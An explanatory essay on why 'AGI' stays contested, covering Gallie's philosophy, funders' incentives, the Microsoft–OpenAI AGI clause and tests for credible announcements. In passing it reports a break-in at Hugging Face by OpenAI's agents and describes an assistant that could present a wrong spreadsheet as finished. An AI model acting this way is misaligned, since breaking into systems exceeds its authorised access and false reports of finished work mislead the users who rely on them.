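Aguilera Briones explains the lasting disagreement with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts, including art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People who fully understand such a concept go on arguing about what it applies to, and more facts don't end the argument.

Gallie gave several conditions. The word must express approval of an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it must stay open to new and unexpected cases. Each side must also know that others use the word differently. Gallie imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, rather than the one with the most points. One team is admired for speed and another for accuracy, and each has supporters who insist that it plays the game as it should be played.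 Both groups may have good reasons, and no further match will prove one of them right.

"Intelligence" fits most of this description. Calling something intelligent is a compliment, intelligence has many parts, and every new machine is an unexpected case. Gallie also thought that people who dispute a concept like this must all trace their use of it to a shared example. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition, but it arguably does, because every definition in the table above takes human beings as its model.

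The comparison with democracy is less convincing in another respect. People fight over that word because they want to live under the system it is used to praise, and two separate words would not satisfy them. Researchers could simply use different names for a machine that does most paid work and one that passes Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Astronomers faced a similar problem with "planet" and voted in 2006 for a definition that excluded Pluto. Some still object, but the vote left nobody confused about what Pluto is like. The dispute over AGI may continue largely for the practical reason that no comparable body exists to hold a vote, rather than because of the concept itself.

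### Whether to drop the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart go further than Aguilera Briones. They argued in 2024 that people define AGI differently because they disagree about which abilities and futures are worth building, so a single shared definition may not even be desirable. In the 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group urged researchers to replace AGI as the field's overall goal with more specific ones.

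Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more hostile to the term. They call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps executives avoid accountability. They recommend asking which social or political problems somebody wants to paper over when that person talks about the promise or threat of AGI. They don't explicitly propose banning the word, but if they are right there is little reason to keep it.

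There is a good practical case for doing without the term "AGI". Hospitals and law firms deciding whether to use Astra need to know how often it makes mistakes on their kind of work, and they learn nothing more from being told that it is AGI. Drew McDermott made a similar point in 1976, when he suggested replacing the name "General Problem Solver" with a description of what the program did.

Hanna and Bender's own description of the technology is weaker. They say a chatbot is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This identifies the mechanism but ignores the tasks it can do, like saying that a pianist is proficient only at pressing keys. Someone who drops the word "general" still needs some way to say that GPT-4 could do many more kinds of task than Deep Blue.

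Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to those who find the term "AGI" too vague to use. He compares AGI to a region whose borders blur only as one gets near. A pilot can fly towards the Alps without knowing exactly where they begin. Deep Blue was outside the region on every definition in the table. A machine that did all paid work, matched adults on all ten abilities and learned any skill as fast as they do would be inside it on every definition. On this view, the term was good enough for planning while every system was far from the border, and one should expect arguments about the border once some systems approach it.

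Disagreement over whether a system is generally intelligent doesn't prove that it is a borderline case, since people also argued about the perceptron in 1958. Calling such systems borderline also implies that general intelligence has a single, fuzzy border, but the definitions measure different things, so a system could clearly meet one and clearly fail another, as GPT-5 did.

But Irving's reply limits the claim in this section's title. Evidence alone can decide a case unless reasonable definitions disagree about it. Nobody yet knows whether they disagree about Astra. Three of the five rows in its table are marked "unmeasured", and filling them in requires testers more than a better definition.

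## Who stood to gain from each claim and denial

Both sides often attribute their opponents' views to self-interest. Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested that some critics want to keep humans special. Such explanations are easy to produce, because almost any remark benefits its speaker somehow. They are more useful if one works out what a person stood to gain before checking whether that person's statements fit.

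### Military money and the perceptron

The US armed forces paid for both early approaches to AI. RAND, where Newell and Shaw worked, got most of its money from Air Force contracts, and the Office of Naval Research funded Rosenblatt's perceptron. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's group. ARPA soon became the main source of money for symbolic AI in the United States.

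The Navy and Rosenblatt both stood to gain from a bold forecast in July 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik nine months earlier, American agencies were anxious to show technical progress, and nobody had yet built the $100,000 machine. Military money also paid for a denial. RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964 and, after some hesitation, published his paper comparing its own researchers' work to alchemy.

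Competition for funds explains more about the perceptron dispute. In 1988 Papert admitted there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*. He wrote that he and Minsky had acted partly because they saw money and effort going to misleading uses of neural networks. He also told the story as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the favour of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA was later renamed DARPA). The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that researchers came to treat the book as proving more than it did because that reading suited the approach that had won.

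This motive is a poor guide to which parts of the book were right. Minsky and Papert had the same interest in their theorems as in their guess about networks with more layers, but the theorems are correct, as their proofs show, and the guess was wrong.

### Lighthill's commission and the cuts

Lighthill's report was meant to help the Science Research Council judge grant applications, and Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh was a major applicant, so Michie had more to lose than almost anyone when he answered it. Lighthill had no AI project of his own to protect, but the historian Jon Agar has found that the council gave him some initial direction, which made the report less independent than it looked. Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, Lighthill would probably have written something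 similar for any sponsor.

British funding for AI shrank after 1973, and research continued mainly at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Funding recovered in 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey computing programme in response to Japan's plans. In the United States, a 1969 amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. That rule would have hurt basic AI research even if every early prediction had come true, so the US cuts are weak evidence that the critics were right.

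### Expert-system vendors and IBM

When Edward Feigenbaum warned Americans about Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1983, he had already co-founded two companies, IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge, that stood to profit from demand for expert systems. National alarm about falling behind Japan was good for their business. Roger Schank had also founded an AI company, but at the 1984 panel in Austin he warned that the field was promising too much.

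IBM profited from both claims and denials. In their obituary of Arthur Samuel, McCarthy and Feigenbaum recalled that IBM's head, Thomas Watson Sr., predicted that a demonstration of Samuel's checkers program would raise the share price by 15 points, and that it did. Historians of the field report that a few years later shareholders were questioning the expense of the research and customers were nervous about "electronic brains". Around 1960 IBM dropped most of its AI work, and its salespeople began to assure customers that computers only do what they are told.

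The 1997 chess match brought IBM worldwide coverage for Deep Blue, a modified version of the RS/6000 SP computer it sold to businesses. IBM paid Kasparov $400,000 for losing, refused a rematch and retired the machine. A rematch would have risked that publicity for little gain. IBM did not use the publicity to claim that it had built an intelligent machine. On its website, its answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence began with "no". Kasparov, who had a reputation to protect, hinted that people had secretly helped the machine.

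IBM made larger claims for Watson. In 2014 it set up a Watson division with a promised $1 billion, then spent roughly $4 billion buying health data companies, most of which it later sold for a reported $1 billion or so. A company interested only in publicity is unlikely to have spent that much. IBM's managers seem to have believed their claims about medicine, though the claims were wrong.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

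For several years, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI attached legal consequences to the word "AGI". The agreement is unusually useful for studying motives because it put the incentives in writing before anyone made a claim.

| Version | Who would decide | What a declaration would change | Reason to claim | Reason to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
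| 2023 (reported) | The board, with a profit test of about $100 billion | Same | OpenAI, once such profits were in reach | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Ends revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights | OpenAI | Microsoft, though less than before |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither | Neither |

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. According to Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says the purpose was to stop Microsoft from misusing the technology. OpenAI could in principle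 escape its largest investor's commercial rights by announcing that it had reached AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to dispute any such announcement.

The 2023 version reportedly made this much harder. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described documents that said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was on course to lose around $5 billion that year and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Under these terms, a machine that could do everything a person can do might not have counted as AGI if it ran at a loss.

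Reports of this test differ. The passage Willison quotes refers to "the ability to generate" the profits, which could be argued from forecasts, whereas heise online describes profits actually made. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is true, declaring AGI was worth less to OpenAI than people assumed.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then owned the rival xAI, was not a party to the contract but tried to use the clause. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore not covered by Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited Microsoft's own "sparks" paper. OpenAI told its staff that GPT-4 was not AGI. It would have gained under the contract by claiming AGI, but it depended on Microsoft's money and computers, and agreeing with Musk would have lost it the lawsuit.

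Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acted more in line with his company's incentives under the contract. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' own AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed world economic growth of 10% as the real test. Later that year, Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI was planning to declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent, but OpenAI made no such declaration.

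In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A favourable verdict would have:

- ended the revenue-sharing agreement
- ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside developers on its Azure cloud
- ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030

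Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Press reports put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of its revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, it would pay $6 billion, so both companies would have had a large financial stake in the panel's verdict on AGI. The announcement left out who would choose the panel and what definition its members would apply.

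Microsoft now also had some reasons to welcome a declaration. It held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion, so it benefited from anything that made OpenAI look more valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares rose on news of the deal. Until a declaration, Microsoft also had to respect limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI.

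The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but abandoned both two months later. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, under the terms it published on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total of US$38bn, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees.

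Brockman made his remarks about Astra four months later. OpenAI had not declared AGI when doing so could have freed it from payments, and its president spoke up once a declaration would have gained it nothing under the contract. That counts against the simplest cynical explanation, that the company claimed AGI to escape the payments. But the same change also made the claim easier to make, because no panel would examine it.

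### The share sale and Altman's remark

OpenAI still had investors to persuade. In early June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale. At about the same time, Sam Altman promised "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, described him as holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

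Altman then appeared on the Sources podcast, in an episode that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September, two days before the Astra launch. According to Information Age, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here or at least close, that declaring its arrival would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". At a preview for important customers, however, he said he expected Astra to invent things that mattered and called this "a very AGI-like thing", as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports.

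The podcast remark served the chief executive's interests, even though he had a product to launch and was belittling the best available slogan for it. If the term is irrelevant, nobody can embarrass OpenAI by showing that Astra fails to meet it, and investors still have superintelligence to wait for. Brockman's wording was similarly useful to a company preparing to sell shares, because a personal belief about a "spiritual concept" is much harder to sue over than a company's statement of fact.

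On 12 September Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him on the work that safety and alignment would require. Citing danger doesn't usually attract shareholders, and he may well have meant it, but he had reportedly been considering a delay since June because of price.

OpenAI raised money more slowly than it wanted. Information Age had put the company's value at more than $852 billion at the time of the launch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion at the end of September. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) says it had reportedly raised $11 billion by November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays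 IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says the company cut its target to no more than $20 billion because investor interest fell short.

OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half, but it's impossible to separate the effect of the AGI claim from the effects of Astra itself and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Investors evidently did not see Brockman's remark as a reason to pay whatever the company asked.

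### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains more generally how promises about AGI attract money. Ordinary hype brings in investment quickly by creating a sense that an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Hardly anyone can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for years.

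On this account, nobody can say exactly what AGI is, what people will use it for or when it will arrive, so each investor can imagine a version worth paying for. Scenarios, prototypes and technical documents make the imagined machine seem real. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these "sociotechnical fictions" because they are imagined but presented with the authority of science. Venture capitalists, who make money from a few enormous successes, fund the work, and their investment then makes the promise look more credible. Vagueness also makes failure harder to see. If a company promises insulin and doesn't deliver it, everyone can tell, but AGI can always be redefined or postponed.

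The deep hype theory describes forecasts well and fits Altman's move from AGI to superintelligence, but it fits claims that AGI has arrived less well. Someone who says that Astra is already generally intelligent has named a machine that others can test, which deep hype is supposed to avoid. The theory's defenders could reply that Brockman's vagueness makes the claim untestable. But if postponing AGI and announcing it are both hype, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory.

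Uncertain long-range promises can also lead to results. The money raised on them paid for systems that have since proved theorems no human had managed to prove. Belsunces Gonçalves grants that such fictions can help create technologies, so the account explains why people invest before there is proof but doesn't settle whether they should.

### What critics gain

Critics also have careers and incomes at stake. Dreyfus built much of his public reputation on a long argument against AI, as Taube briefly had. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A critic whose best-known work says that general machines are impossible or absurd would lose a lot by conceding that one exists. Belsunces Gonçalves presents the paper as a contribution to the emerging field of "hype studies", which depends on there being hype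 to study and held its first conference at the author's own university.

Some critics also want support for a rival method. Gary Marcus has argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and has founded companies of his own. François Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory pursuing a different approach based on writing programs. He also co-founded ARC Prize, which attracts competitors and donors partly because machines keep failing its tests. Minsky and Papert had similar interests in 1969.

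People inside the industry can also profit from denial. In August, Fortune (2025) described a retreat from talk of AGI. Altman had called it "not a super-useful term", and both Andrew Ng, who invests in companies that apply existing AI, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had called it overhyped. Ng's companies benefit if customers stop waiting for something better, and Sacks's opposition to strict regulation is easier to defend if nothing drastic is coming. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, is harder to explain this way, because his interests presumably changed little between April, when he expected AGI within three to five years, and that summer, when he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

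### Statements against interest

Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony if the original speaker was saying something damaging to himself, because people seldom do so unless they believe it. The same test is useful for claims and denials of machine general intelligence, provided one first establishes what each speaker stood to gain or lose.

Several claimants spoke against their own interests. Ernst and Newell documented how little the General Problem Solver could do. Schank predicted trouble for an industry in which he owned a company. In January 2025, as rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman wrote that it would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told people to cut their expectations by "100x", according to Fortune (2025). At the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still gave it a reason to encourage the rumours. But the denial may also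 have served OpenAI, since inflated rumours could have made its next product a disappointment.

Critics have also made admissions against their own interest. Davis and Morgenstern announced the defeat of their own test, and Hofstadter said language models had shown that he had been naive. ARC Prize published Astra's near-perfect score and admitted that one of its expectations had been wrong.

Some people spoke against their own interests, which would hardly ever happen if interests determined what people said. But these cases are a minority, and they show only that the speaker was sincere, as Hofstadter presumably was in 1979 when he made his mistaken prediction about chess.

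A motive affects how much a statement is worth as evidence, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's new system is general by some fixed definition. Suppose too that the company would certainly want to say so if it were true, and would do so 90% of the time. What the announcement adds depends on how often the company would make it if it were false:

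| Chance of the announcement if the system is not general | Chance that the system is general, given the announcement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the middle row, the calculation is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39. A company with a stronger motive belongs further down the table. In the last row, the company would be equally likely to make the announcement whether or not its machine was general, so the announcement provides no evidence and the listener's estimate stays at 30%. The motive doesn't lower the estimate below 30%, so it is a mistake to conclude that Astra is not general because OpenAI needed money. Likewise, a denial from a critic with a book to sell may provide no evidence, but it doesn't make the machine any more likely to be general.

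## What would make an announcement of generality credible

A company will always want its announcement of a general machine to be believed, but a true announcement is more credible if the company makes it in a way that would be risky if the claim were false. Past episodes suggest seven conditions for such an announcement.

| Condition | Episode that shows the need |
|---|---|
| State the definition | Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" in September 2026 and did not say what AGI was |
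| Name the exact system and harness | Critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing scores for its Llama 4 model that came from an internal version |
| Fix the standard before the result | After Deep Blue won, people could not agree on what beating Kasparov had been supposed to show |
| Let outsiders test the system on unseen tasks, with people as a baseline | Cyc did well in its makers' demonstration in 1994 but could handle very few of Vaughan Pratt's questions |
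| Report failures and reliability | Watson's "unsafe and incorrect" cancer advice stayed in internal IBM documents until STAT published extracts in 2018 |
| Disclose interests | Edward Feigenbaum's warning about Japan in 1983 was good for two companies he had co-founded |
| Allow time for checking | OpenAI staff said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, and soon deleted the posts |

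These conditions don't require everyone to agree on a definition. A company could choose an easy definition, meet the other six conditions, and make a credible claim to a modest achievement. Most of the conditions apply to denials too. A critic who says that Astra is not general should define "general" and say which result would change that verdict.

### Five months of checking in physics

On 14 September 2015 two detectors in the United States recorded what looked like a gravitational wave, a ripple in space that Einstein's theory predicts and that nobody had detected directly. The team announced the discovery on 11 February 2016. Collins (2021), a sociologist at Cardiff University who watched the whole process from the inside, writes in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* that the physicists spent the five months in between working feverishly, looking for every flaw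 they could reasonably imagine.

Almost everyone who understood the detectors was already on the team, so the best criticism had to come from within it. The physicists had practised for this in 2010, when a few colleagues secretly added a fake signal to the data. The rest spent about six months analysing it and drafting a paper before they learned it was fake.

AI companies are in a similar position, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for its maker. Collins wants the field to become its own harshest critic, and thinks it can, since its funding is now secure. He distinguishes criticism meant to change specialists' minds from criticism meant to win over onlookers. Misdescribing the opponent's position makes the first kind fail but can make the second more effective. "AGI has arrived" and "AI is a con" are both addressed mainly to onlookers.

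The comparison with physics has limits. The physicists knew that a detection would be the same predicted waveform at two sites 3,000 kilometres apart, arriving within about a hundredth of a second and too strong to be a coincidence of noise. Nobody has such a description of generality. A company that held back a product for five months would also lose customers to its rivals, though it could sell the model at once and postpone only the statement that the model is general. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra itself to add safety tests, which shows that the company can wait when it thinks the reason is good enough.

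### The Erdős posts

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, first author of the "sparks" paper and by then at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 was superhuman at searching the literature. It had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it twenty years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten more problems that were "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

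The first post was accurate and the last was false, although the writers were describing much the same kind of result. Bloom called Weil's version "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. The Decoder also criticises Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

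One message to Bloom before posting would have prevented the episode. Marcus writes that it ended quickly, with mathematicians and AI researchers in revolt within hours. They could react so fast because the claim was about ten particular problems, and anyone could look up the papers. A sceptic who wants to check the claim that "AGI has arrived" has nothing comparable to look up.

### Why a theorem has a checker

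Thirteen months later, mathematicians accepted a far bigger claim within a day. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

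Their checks followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what it is supposed to mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a slightly different one?
4. Could a bug in the checker have let a false proof through?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The problem also occurs in practice. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

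The fourth question also matters in practice. In July 2026 the proof checker Lean accepted an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, because of a bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that a week-old version of a second, independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug in Lean an hour after receiving the report.

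For the Riemann hypothesis, people therefore ran several checkers written by different teams. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log in which all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. He ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose employee had announced the proof. That connection matters little here, unlike in most audits, because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the same checkers.

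Only Buzzard's first question needs human judgement. Experts had already answered it for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis before Alpöge's release. Generality has no agreed statement, so a checker has nothing to compare a result with.

Unlike a proof, which covers every case of a theorem, a test also covers only the tasks in it. Suppose testers draw 100 tasks at random from a long list and a model succeeds at all of them. A model that fails at 3% of the list would have only a 5% chance of doing so well (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3%. If it succeeded at 300 out of 300, they could be as confident that the rate is below 1%. But these figures apply only to the list, and testers can't randomly sample tasks that nobody has thought of.

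### Ten tasks fixed in advance

The next best thing to a checker is a list of tasks that both sides accept before anyone knows the result. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published such a list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality.

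| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
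| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, likewise | The very best |
| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, likewise | The very best |
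| 10 | Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | The very best |

Under their bet, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI fails, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it succeeds. Judges acceptable to both will decide. To exclude machines built for a single task, the terms allow only around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

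Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) had already listed this bet's programming and proof tasks, along with cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of the bet, so a system with no body could win.

After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, according to a post quoted in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He had predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four by the end of that year (*2025 in AI predictions*), which allowed for more progress than he later reported.

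His count may already be out of date for the tenth task. Xena describes how Anthropic turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, which Buzzard managed to compile once the company lent him a 96-core machine. That is much harder than converting a typical paper, but the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Today's systems could quite possibly do it.

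The ninth task is harder to judge. The Riemann hypothesis is as important as mathematical results get, but Alpöge guided Claude expertly for months, which is more than "little or no human involvement". For the fourth task, Astra learned ARC's hidden games in fewer moves than most people, but those are small grid puzzles, and the task covers "almost any" video game.

The list has a flaw that favours Marcus. A system may fail two tasks and still win, but tasks 7 to 9 all require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a winner must complete at least one of them. An ordinary adult would lose badly, so failure would be weak evidence against generality, as it is in Turing's game. One reader pointed out at the time that these three tasks go beyond AGI, and Forrester made a similar complaint after Astra's launch.

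Success would be strong evidence of generality, but the rules exclude only ten completely separate systems and would allow two or three, each partly tailored to its tasks. The judges may say how general the winners are, and that opinion might be more useful than the verdict for settling a claim that general intelligence has arrived.

### Evidence that belongs to another system

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Because the tests predate Astra, nobody can have designed them to make it look good or bad. They include Turing's game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (go into a strange house and make a cup of coffee), the robot student test (enrol at a university and earn a degree) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (do the jobs that people are paid to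 do).

The comparison includes evidence on several aspects of general intelligence, but no direct tests of Astra on others. Even the entry for Turing's game cites results from earlier GPT models. It is reasonable to expect Astra, a newer model, to do at least as well, but that is an inference.

The AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of one. The forced Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a stronger model than Astra, but OpenAI disclosed it within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, so anyone following the news that week could easily have credited it to Astra. Simon's 1957 list of narrow programs had the same weakness, since it combined abilities that no single program had.

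In mathematics, too, evidence for one thing can be mistaken for evidence for another. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The computer's check is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, and other launch figures changed after publication. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five measurements had changed. Astra's listed rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed mathematics test score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some edits favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by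 a few points from run to run.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, sensibly suggested that a company that revises a published score should say what changed. The company should also say how many questions the test contained. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford found that Astra's technical documentation did not give this number for the internal test. A rate of 4.2% could mean 2 errors in 48 answers or 210 in 5,000, and a reader could learn very little from the first.

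Reliability also depends on how a system fails. OpenAI reports that Astra spent about 40 minutes on each desktop task in OSWorld 2.0 and failed just over a quarter of them. A user would want to know what happened in those cases, because an assistant that hands over a wrong spreadsheet as finished may do far more harm than one that wastes 40 minutes and then reports that it is stuck.

### Three announcements compared

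The table rates Simon's address, the "sparks" paper, and Brockman's and Huang's statements about Astra.

| Condition | Simon, 1957 | "Sparks", 2023 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly: the range of the human mind, but "think" and "learn" left undefined | Partly: defined AGI, but not how much counts as a spark | No |
| System and harness | Partly: named several programs, none of them general | Partly: named a version that outsiders could not use | Partly: named Astra, but Brockman called ARC-AGI-3 saturated without naming the harness |
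| Standard fixed first | Partly: four dated predictions, none of them about one general machine | No: researchers made up tasks as they went | No: ARC Prize had said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI |
| Outside tests, unseen tasks, human baseline | No | Partly: new programming problems and human scores, but no outside testers | Partly: all three, but for one kind of task |
| Failures and reliability | Partly: said that successes were "still very few" | Yes: a long account of errors | Partly: published weak scores, but altered some figures without explanation |
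| Interests | Partly: his own work was among the examples | Partly: Microsoft's name was on the paper | Partly: Brockman mentioned the Microsoft contract, and Huang's post mentioned Nvidia's processors |
| Time for checking | Partly: the Logic Theorist had been running for 15 months | Partly: tests before release, but only by insiders | No: Brockman spoke on launch day |

Another person might mark some of these conditions differently, and they are not equally important, so adding up the marks would be a mistake. A definition matters most, because without one nobody can tell whether the evidence for the other conditions is relevant.

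The "sparks" paper does best, and it also made the weakest claim of the three. It followed months of looking for GPT-4's failures, which probably contributed to the choice of such a cautious word. The Astra statements made the strongest claim and worded it least carefully, but they had better outside evidence than the other two. ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden games and compared it with people it had not chosen for their skill at puzzles. OpenAI deserves some credit for submitting to that test. If Brockman had said, "Astra learns unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than most people, with this harness", hardly anyone could have objected.

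Disclosure did little for Huang's credibility. His interest was obvious, since he was thanking a customer for using his chips. Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive, while the head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee", according to Fortune (2026). Readers who know about an interest can discount the speaker's claim, but they still need evidence from somebody else. The expert panel in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft might have supplied some.

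### Thresholds for particular abilities

OpenAI handled another announcement about Astra that week quite differently, saying that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fried, this means that Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in a range of well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

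This claim meets several of the conditions that the AGI claim fails. It has a definition, and the threshold belongs to a safety policy that OpenAI first published in 2023, long before Astra existed. It also led OpenAI to delay the release and then restrict the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A declaration of AGI, by contrast, no longer changes anything in OpenAI's main contract.

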